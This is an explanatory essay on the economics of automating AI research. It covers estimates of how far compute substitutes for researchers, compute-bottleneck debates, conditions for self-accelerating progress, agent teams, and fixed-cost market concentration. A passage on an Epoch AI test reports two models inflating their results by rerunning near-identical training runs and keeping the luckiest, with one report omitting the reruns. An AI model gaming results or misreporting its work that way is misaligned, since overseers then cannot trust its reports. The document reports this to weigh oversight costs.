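Both results come from the observation that the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. An item's share of a budget can grow because it has replaced something else, or because it is a necessity that nothing can replace and its price has risen. A household might spend more of its income on train tickets because fares have fallen and it has given up its car, or more on rent because rents have gone up and it has nowhere else to live.

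Whether compute can replace researchers depends on whether we measure it in operations or in near-frontier experiments. The price of a single operation fell steeply relative to wages. If operations are the right measure, the companies bought far more of something that was getting cheaper, and compute was replacing labour. But training runs grew faster than operations got cheaper, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. If experiments are the right measure, the companies kept paying for something whose price was rising, presumably because extra researchers could not replace it.

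Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each formula. The data for raw compute are better, but if the raw-compute formula were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and point out that nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute, which is where the two formulas differ.

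### The missing data on experiments

The biggest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for experiments. They took OpenAI's reported 2024 ratio of research to training spending, one to three, and applied it to every company in every year. The regression's constant term would absorb the error if the true ratio were different but fixed, but the error would matter a great deal if the ratio had changed over the decade.

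The problem is worst for the near-frontier formula. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the calculated number of near-frontier experiments never changes, whatever the companies did. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the regression seems to account for 98 per cent of the variation. In effect, the regression measures how headcount moved with prices and training compute, and contains no information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

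The raw-compute estimate is less fragile, but its compute figures are still far too low. For OpenAI in 2024, the method implies roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations of experiment compute, which would have cost a few tens of millions of dollars at that year's rental prices. The company reportedly spent $1 billion. If the method misses the same proportion of compute every year, the estimate of σ is unaffected, but nobody knows whether it does.

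The method also assumes that each company had the mix of people and chips it wanted at the going prices. The bidding war for researchers suggests otherwise. A company that can't find enough qualified people at any reasonable wage will end up with a lot of compute per employee even if compute is a poor replacement for them, and the regression will make the shortage look like substitution.

Whitfill and Wu reran the numbers in several ways:

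| Version | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The gap between the formulas appears in every version, so it isn't caused by a few odd observations. But all the versions use the same fixed ratio, so they can't show whether that ratio is right. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.67, so σ could still be below 1.

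The σ of 0.89 in the last row would make even raw compute a weak complement to researchers. The adjustment treats better algorithms as a fall in the price of compute, because an experiment that needs half the operations costs half as much. That is reasonable, but the same improvement also lets each chip do twice as many experiments, and the check adjusts only the price. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, adjusting the quantity as well would bring σ back up to roughly 1.5. This rough calculation, which assumes steady trends, suggests that compute and researchers are still substitutes under the raw-compute formula, though weaker ones than the main estimate implies.

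### An earlier estimate from image recognition

Three years earlier, Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson had reached an answer between these two extremes in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They studied 136 results on two standard computer vision tests, from models published between 2012 and 2021. In one test, a model names the main object in a photograph, and in the other, it finds and labels every object in a scene.

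Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the compute used to train each model and measured how far the model improved on the earlier ones that researchers were using as a baseline. Because a headcount of the research team would have ignored differences in ability, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning publications to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' records. The network compressed the information about the authors into a single number, which the study used as the team's "human capital". This number predicted citations several times better than the usual measures, such as the authors' previous citations, but citations are only a rough guide to how good a researcher is.

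The table shows how much faster progress was with 1 per cent more of each input, and what share of its budget a cost-conscious laboratory should then spend on compute:

| Task | 1% more compute | 1% more human capital | Implied share for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the main object | 0.11–0.14% | 0.25–0.35% | 29–31% |
| Finding every object | 0.25% | 0.32–0.35% | 41–44% |
| Both tasks together | 0.15–0.18% | 0.28–0.30% | 34–37% |

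For both tasks together, doubling compute would speed up progress by 11 to 13 per cent, and doubling human capital, through better or larger teams, would speed it up by 21 to 23 per cent. Although compute added less, it still mattered much more than equipment does in most of American science, where equipment usually accounts for less than 20 per cent of research spending.

These figures assume a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which σ is 1. To test this assumption, Besiroglu and colleagues added a regression term that should be zero if σ is 1 and should otherwise grow with the imbalance between compute and human capital. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1, and were slightly above it for the tasks with the most data.

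The tight clustering makes the result look more certain than it is. The test uses an approximation that works well only when σ is close to 1, so it is better at confirming that value than at detecting one far from it. It also measures compute the wrong way for this question, counting the operations used to train the published model rather than the experiments that led up to it. Part of compute's apparent contribution is therefore just that bigger models score better, which is little help in judging whether more experiments can make up for fewer researchers.

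### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Much of the interest in σ comes from people who want to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. If σ is well below 1, a shortage of compute for experiments would soon hold these systems back.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that this would happen. It was published before Whitfill and Wu's estimates and draws on evidence from the rest of the economy, where inputs often complement one another. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If research had the same σ, with equal weights on its two inputs, unlimited research labour would speed it up by a factor of about five at most.

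Among the software fields that Epoch AI has compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress in algorithms, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but, as the article acknowledges, it doesn't show how well researchers could manage without them. Better programming tools have also automated much of the coding in research without causing a surge in discoveries. This is evidence that slow research tasks limit the gains from speeding up others, which is related to σ but distinct from it. Epoch AI describes all of this evidence as low in quality, and it expects a severe bottleneck by default but doesn't claim to have shown one.

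Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), arguing mainly that low values of σ imply implausibly low limits on how much AI progress could speed up. Economists' estimates for other industries, converted to σ, run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If those values held in AI research, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could speed up progress by a factor of only 2 at the low end and 100 at the high end. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

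Davidson's reason is that researchers with plenty of time could get much more out of the same chips. They could design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early, use smaller models and speed up every piece of code. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so there is little reason to expect its σ to match an AI laboratory's. This is a persuasive argument against borrowing the figure of 0.7, but a weaker one for any particular number, because the ceilings Davidson considers plausible are his own judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

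The exact value of σ matters even within Davidson's range. If labour and compute have equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of 10 when σ is 0.83 and 32 when it is 1, though Davidson says the value makes little difference until labour has grown enormously.

He has a stronger case when he warns against stretching the formula so far. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. Over that range, a σ of 0.5 and a σ of 2 give nearly the same results, as the table of examples shows, and nobody has checked that the same formula holds when one input grows a thousandfold. The estimates also come from adding more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good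 as its best.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson also argues that when algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. The natural objection, which underlies Whitfill and Wu's second formula, is that the largest models keep growing too, and researchers need experiments near that size.

Davidson answers that researchers may learn to draw conclusions from smaller and smaller runs, which would mean that *x* rises over time in Whitfill and Wu's formula. He also points out that training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past decade, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed down, and he sees no sign that it did.

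The historical argument is good but not decisive. Leading companies increased their budgets much faster than the world's stock of chips grew, so each of them may have run as many near-frontier experiments as ever. Experiments that count as small have also become larger. A run on a few hundred modern chips is tiny for OpenAI, but it would have been beyond most laboratories ten years ago.

Researchers could probably find some improvements with very little compute but would miss others. The Transformer beat its predecessor even in small experiments, while the Chinchilla rule made little difference until models were large. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how one design will improve with scale is easier than telling which of fifty designs will still be ahead at full size.

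Past growth in compute makes a very low σ for raw compute hard to believe. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so if they are strong complements, adding compute without more researchers should help as little as adding researchers without more compute. If compute started at half of a laboratory's research budget and the amount of compute then grew 10,000-fold relative to labour, a σ of 0.7 implies that its share of the budget should have fallen to about 2 per cent. At OpenAI it is well over half. Someone who believes in a severe bottleneck can respond that the input to count is near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown in the same way. The dispute then depends on how small a useful experiment can be.

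Substitution may also become easier over time. Davidson borrows Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms can't do much with a sudden influx of workers at first, but gradually invent ways of working that suit the new balance of inputs. σ would then be low over a year and close to 1 over decades. A laboratory that suddenly lost most of its chips would waste many of its researchers' hours at first, but after a few years it might have become very good at learning from small models. Davidson thinks that fast automated researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. This is speculation, since they would still have to wait for experiments to show which new methods worked.

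### What a cut in compute might do

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects that if a company kept the same human researchers but had only a fifth of the compute, its progress in algorithms would be about half as fast. If AI systems did all the research, he expects the same cut would make progress about 3.5 times slower, because the company would also have fewer automated researchers.

These are judgements, not measurements. Greenblatt got the first by assuming Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of about 0.5 on compute, which gives a slowdown of 2.2 times. He also derived an exponent of 0.43 from survey answers behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, which gives a slowdown of 2.0 times. A different σ would not change the result much. With equal weights, a fivefold cut in compute slows research effort by a factor of 3.0 if σ is 0.5 and 1.9 if σ is 2. The weights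 matter about as much. If compute's weight is two-thirds, as OpenAI's budget suggests, Cobb-Douglas gives a factor of 2.9.

People who disagree strongly about how much a thousandfold increase in research labour would speed up progress can therefore nearly agree about the effect of losing some chips. On almost any view, a company that lost four-fifths of its compute would still make progress, but much more slowly.

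Forecasts over several years depend more heavily on the assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. The paper calls one of its key assumptions contestable. It checks its model against two families of open-weight AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and those trained with more compute can complete longer tasks, as expected. This check doesn't test whether researchers with fewer chips would find fewer new methods.

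### Experiments that would separate the views

Better statistics on past spending are unlikely to settle whether compute can replace researchers, because companies choose their own budgets. A company that expects a breakthrough may hire more people and buy more chips at the same time, and an outsider can't tell which produced the result. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much they discover.

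Large cuts in compute would be more informative than small ones, and cheaper than large increases. With equal weights on researchers and compute, a team with half the usual compute would achieve between 67 and 73 per cent of the usual research effort for any σ between 0.5 and 2, and chance differences between teams would hide the effect of σ. With a hundredth of the compute, it would achieve 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, 10 per cent if σ is 1 and 30 per cent if σ is 2. A modest number of teams might be enough to distinguish these values of σ.

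Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, which would help to separate the effect of σ from that of the weights. They recognise that this would be expensive, because a company would have to leave some of its best-paid people short of chips. AI agents could replace the researchers in such an experiment. A company can run many identical copies of an agent, which removes the differences in ability that make human teams hard to compare. However, the results would apply to people only if people and agents use compute in similar ways.

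The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Their answer for doubling both would give an estimate of λ, the parallelisation penalty. Their other answers would have to be remarkably precise to give an estimate of σ, because doubling one input raises research effort by 33 per cent on one view and 46 per cent on another. Questions about ten times as many researchers, or a tenth of the compute, would produce larger differences between the two views, but managers have less experience of such changes.

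None of this would show whether discoveries made with small budgets still work in the largest models. To test this, Ho and Whitfill propose scaling experiments, in which researchers try methods that look good in small training runs in progressively larger ones. If small runs reliably identify the best methods, researchers can get much more research out of a fixed stock of chips, and σ for raw compute is the better guide. If the ranking of methods keeps changing as models grow, near-frontier experiments are the input that matters. The largest scaling experiment requires a training run at the frontier, which only a few companies can afford, and they have little reason to publish the results.

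Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. Previous studies mostly relied on published models, whose developers had changed both at once. If most of the progress came from data, researchers would need to know how much compute it takes to produce and filter good data, which might differ from the amount needed to test a new network design.

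The length of such experiments would also matter. If Jones is right that firms slowly learn to use a new balance of inputs, a month-long trial would make compute look harder to replace than it is. The teams with few chips would need enough time to change how they work, but a year is a long time to hold a budget fixed in a company whose compute normally grows severalfold in that time.

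## What changes when AI systems do the research

A company that wants another thousand researchers has to find them and persuade them to move. If too few exist, training more takes about a decade. If AI systems can do the same work, the company only needs enough chips to run another thousand copies, so it can buy research labour by paying for inference compute.

Suppose that one copy of an automated researcher uses one H100 full-time. This assumption is only illustrative, because a large model runs on many chips at once and those chips serve many users. At two dollars an hour, running the copy day and night would cost about $17,500 a year, while Anthropic's personnel cost about $600,000 each for half a year. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the end of 2025, and it could have run about 170,000 copies on a tenth of the chips it had then.

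The number of copies can also grow without any new chips. If better algorithms halve the compute that each copy needs, the company can run twice as many. The extra copies can look for further improvements, which would let the company run still more. Human research has no such feedback loop, because better algorithms don't increase the supply of trained researchers.

### When the loop speeds itself up

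Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that this loop could overcome the diminishing returns that normally slow research down. The idea production function gives the condition. Assume full substitution, meaning that AI systems can do everything human researchers do. Assume also that the company has a fixed number of chips, *K*, for running them, and never runs short of compute for experiments. If *A* measures how many copies each chip can run, research effort is *A* × *K*, and the growth rate becomes

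(dA/dt)/A = δ × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each improvement in *A* now adds research labour, which speeds up progress by a factor of *A*^λ, but it also uses up an idea, which slows progress by a factor of *A*^β. If λ is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating even with no new chips or people. If it is smaller, progress slows down even though the number of automated researchers keeps rising.

For example, with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 7 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 15 years. Economists call this a singularity. No real technology could double for ever, so the formula must fail before then, but it could still describe a long period of acceleration. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.6, each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the one before.

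With the values that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses for technology in general, a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last. The argument for an explosion therefore depends on AI software being much easier to improve than most technology. Economists have estimated the ratio of λ to β for software by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs, as Jones did for the whole economy. A ratio above 1 meets the condition. Tadepalli collects these estimates:

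| Field | λ/β | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

All of them are well above the 0.25 to 0.32 that economists found for the American economy, but only the last has a range entirely above 1.

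These estimates may also measure the wrong thing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they use training efficiency, the compute needed to produce a model, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Some of the measured progress may also have been possible only because training compute grew throughout the period. For example, the Transformer's advantage over earlier designs kept widening as models got bigger. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not count on such gains, so the true ratio for the loop may be lower than the table shows.

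### More copies and more tasks

Full substitution is a strong assumption, because AI systems can already do some research tasks but not others. Like Benjamin Jones, Tadepalli treats research as a collection of tasks that can only partly replace one another. AI progress then consists of gains in capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and in efficiency, which is the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

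Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of 1,000 more, but only on the tasks AI can handle. With Tadepalli's formula and the value it uses for substitution between tasks (0.61), the laboratory's total research effort, measured in human researchers, would be:

| | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute worth 1,000 researchers | about 430 | about 1,100 |
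| Compute worth 10,000 researchers | about 550 | about 6,800 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises research effort by just over a quarter. The 100 people still have to do the other half by themselves, so even unlimited compute could not raise the total above the work of about 590 researchers. Gains in capability are limited by the amount of compute, because the same chips have to cover every task AI learns. With compute worth 1,000 researchers, the laboratory can never do the work of more than 1,100, however many tasks AI can do.

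Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both components to improve quickly enough:

λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

When technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) per cent. σ (sigma) measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. If η is 1, the first condition is λ greater than β, as before. The second condition is easier to meet when σ is higher, because the tasks left to people then delay the rest of the work less. Neither condition requires AI to take over every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking quickly enough.

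### How close AI research is to the threshold

Tadepalli divides each side of the problem into growth rates that outsiders can estimate. The results are "returns", and each has to exceed 1:

| | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

The efficiency figure comes from comparing annual growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) with annual growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). At those rates, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges. Progress accelerated in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of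 an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence, which is poor.

The efficiency estimate is a weighted average of four others, with half the weight on a study of how quickly it became cheaper to get a fixed score on a science exam from open-weight models. Alone, three of the four would give efficiency returns between 1.07 and 1.36. The fourth would give about 0.1, because it counts only the 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues found would help small models as much as large ones. That is probably too low, since they ran no experiments on better training data, but little is known about progress without more compute. Leaving out the fourth estimate would raise the average to about 1.26.

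Efficiency returns also depend on which research inputs one counts. If one counts experiment compute as well as staff, inputs have grown about 3.2-fold a year, and returns fall to 0.8. Tadepalli includes this as the extreme of the range for research inputs.

The capability estimate looks safer but rests on few observations. It starts from the time horizon, a measure by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the best models' time horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The 60 per cent figure depends on how common very long tasks are, and only 15 of the tasks behind it took people more than four hours.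 If the same calculation includes tasks of one to four hours, each doubling automates about 30 per cent, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear goal, which much research lacks.

Even with a return of 1.07, progress would speed up only gradually. With full substitution and a λ of 0.5, efficiency would have to double ten times, a thousandfold improvement, for the pace of progress to rise by about 25 per cent. With a return of 0.93, the pace would fall by about 23 per cent over the same ten doublings. In the first few years, therefore, whether the true value is just above or just below 1 matters less than the jump in research labour when the AI systems start work.

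The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so automated researchers who have to wait for chips would progress more slowly than it predicts. How much more slowly depends on whether labour can replace experiments, which is disputed. The model also treats better-than-human judgement only as a gain in efficiency, so it may underestimate progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest writing AI labour as *C*^γ × *K*, where *C* is capability and *K* is inference compute. If γ were 3, doubling the capability of each copy would increase AI labour as much as running eight times as many copies. They consider the link from capability to research effort the hardest part of the loop to measure.

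### When the wider economy joins the loop

Tadepalli keeps the number of chips fixed, which is reasonable over a few months. Over several years, better AI could help engineers design better chips, and revenue from AI could pay for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add both effects to a model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback from technological progress across sectors and from higher economic output is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

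A loop that would die out in software alone can therefore keep going with help from outside software. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the economy still reaches a singularity within six years. They describe the simulation as simple. Its timing deserves less confidence than the condition itself, because the additional loops depend on physical production. A company can copy an improved algorithm to every data centre in an afternoon, but it has to build a chip factory before it can benefit from a better chip design.

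### Dividing the work among a million copies

All these models keep λ fixed, however many researchers there are. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as much research labour makes progress a thousand times as fast, and a trillion times as much makes it a million times as fast. Trammell argues that no fixed λ can be right over such a range, because at any moment people know how to divide a research problem into only a limited number of useful pieces, and any further researchers add nothing.

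Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results together. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.) Whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for using them together, sets the pace. What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly this technology improves:

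- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual condition for an explosion still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth won't keep accelerating.

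A ratio of λ to β below 1 would still rule out an explosion from software alone, but a ratio above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one, because it doesn't measure how many researchers can usefully work at once.

Part of the limit comes from experiments that have to run in sequence. A laboratory with enough chips can test ten unrelated ideas in three days if each test takes three days. But if each test depends on the result of the previous one, the ten tests take thirty days, however many copies of the AI system are available. Only faster chips or shorter tests would reduce that time.

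The rest comes from coordination, where AI systems have some advantages over people. Brooks's new programmers took up a month of a colleague's time, but a new copy of an AI system can start with everything the other copies know. Copies can also read one another's code and experiment logs directly, and they won't leave to found a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do. Trammell expects a large one-off improvement in how many researchers can work together, followed by a return to slower growth.

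But the similarity between copies of an AI model is a disadvantage. If ten teams each pick one of ten equally promising ideas independently, they will cover about 6.5 of them on average, while ten copies of a model that all prefer the same idea will cover one. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may learn to make copies that think differently, but today a group of copies is less varied than a group of people of the same size.

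To measure the limit on how many AI agents can usefully work on one problem, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of them the same well-defined task, such as making NanoGPT, a small public language model, cheaper to train. Researchers would see how much each group achieves in a fixed time, and at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. They could then run the test again with better coordination tools to see whether the limit rises.

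In this test, a bigger group would also use up the easy improvements sooner, so its progress could slow because the remaining ideas are harder, which would look like crowding. One way to separate the two effects is to measure how long each group takes to reach the same improvement. The groups would then face equally hard ideas, and any shortfall in speed would come from working in parallel. Even so, the result for NanoGPT might not apply to a frontier model, whose experiments take much longer.

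### What teams of agents can do so far

Large numbers of AI agents already work together on mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours 440 people work in a year. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

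This shows that thousands of agents can contribute to one difficult result in less than four days. It doesn't give a value for λ, which OpenAI could have estimated only by also trying the same problem with fewer agents. If λ were 0.5, for example, 1,000 agents would have taken about twelve days and used less than a third of the agent-hours. For a company racing a competitor, the extra agents might still have been worth the money.

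Credit for the proof is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. The dispute also matters to the economics of research, because laboratories pay their best researchers to choose the approach. The agents saved an enormous amount of labour either way, but they made that choice only if they found the method themselves.

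Mathematics suits large teams of AI agents unusually well, because the agents can work on separate steps and a computer can check each one. AI research also uses computers to test ideas, but the results contain random variation, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can invent a new training method. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when the methods were compared after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

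Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest ones. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. Someone therefore has to check everything the agents report, which uses up some of the human labour they were supposed to save. No human staff could check the work of a million automated researchers.

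Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better, but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, and Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

This was a single task with a high standard. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough for its inventors to publish, and many human teams with the same chips might not have found anything as good. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. The result is good evidence that these two models could not replace a strong research team in 2026, but we can't tell from it how long that will remain true.

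Other tests support the same conclusion. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account of the study, argues that most earlier tests overstate agents' abilities because they rely on tasks where success is easy to verify. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on 25 machine-learning problems for which agents had to design their own experiments and choose how to measure success. All five models tested fell short of the target.

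In Tadepalli's terms, AI has become very good at some research tasks, but people still have to do others. Adding agents may therefore greatly speed up work on a problem whose solution a computer can check, but on an open-ended project it mostly produces more output for people to judge.

### Whether AI is already speeding up research

AI companies use far more AI in their own research than they did a year ago. The Decoder reports that AI output per OpenAI researcher, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), more than doubled with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's researchers use the model for everything from debugging to running experiments. If the price per token stayed the same, OpenAI's spending per researcher on agents also more than doubled.

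Spending and token counts measure an input to research. A company that doubles its spending on agents presumably expects them to be worth it, but it may be paying for longer reasoning about the same work, or for experiments that fail. Token counts also don't measure what the agents would have achieved without human researchers. Estimating the strength of the loop would require knowing how much the agents sped up the research.

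Pretraining loss comes closer to measuring output. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The scale is logarithmic, and a loss of 0.69 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The faster rate reduces that effective number of tokens by about 14 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent before.

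One would expect an acceleration if AI had begun to improve the methods used to train AI, but also if OpenAI had fixed an old problem. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released the benefits of two years of ordinary human research at once, using compute it had not been able to exploit before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this account is right, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has caught up.

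We can't tell from the published data which of these explanations is right. OpenAI's total compute had also been growing about fourfold a year, whereas the feedback condition assumes that compute stays the same. Better evidence would be the losses of models trained with equal amounts of compute in different years, and a record of which improvements agents found.

Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Most of the progress in between came from the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, makes the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities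 for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

Progress in loss can therefore speed up when progress in overall ability doesn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices combining many tests of ability show no break to match the one in the loss data. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models benefit from producing more tokens. The indices are an imperfect check because the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The loss data may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI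 tested the models on a small sample of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

Anthropic's models have been improving faster on tests of ability. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that to AI agents, which were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because it adopted the same technique later. If AI were adding a further acceleration, one might expect OpenAI's progress to have sped up a second time, but nostalgebraist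 sees no sign of that in the benchmark index.

METR had access to better evidence than the public does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster.

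## Why research costs could leave few firms at the front

The cost of developing an AI model is a fixed cost, meaning that it does not depend on how many customers use the model. A company with many customers can spread this cost among them, so it can charge less than a smaller rival and still make money. If research is expensive enough, the market may support only a few companies at the front, even if AI systems do most of the research.

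### How a fixed cost favours size

Suppose a company spends $10 billion developing a model and then $2 on computing power for each unit of service it sells. Its average cost is

average cost per unit = $2 + $10 billion ÷ number of units sold

A company that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $3 per unit, and one that sells 2 billion has an average cost of $7. At a price of $4, the larger company makes a profit of $10 billion and the smaller one loses $6 billion, even if their models are equally good.

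Splitting the market also wastes money. One company can supply 10 billion units for $30 billion. Two companies that each supply half of them spend $40 billion between them, because both pay for the research. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, write the condition as

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

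where C is the total cost of supplying a given quantity. Railways are the usual example, because a second line between the same two towns costs about as much as the first and adds little.

Two companies with these costs would find it hard to share the market. As long as the price is above $2, each can gain customers by charging slightly less than the other. If the price falls to $2, neither recovers its $10 billion. One will eventually have to leave, unless their services differ enough that customers won't switch for a small saving.

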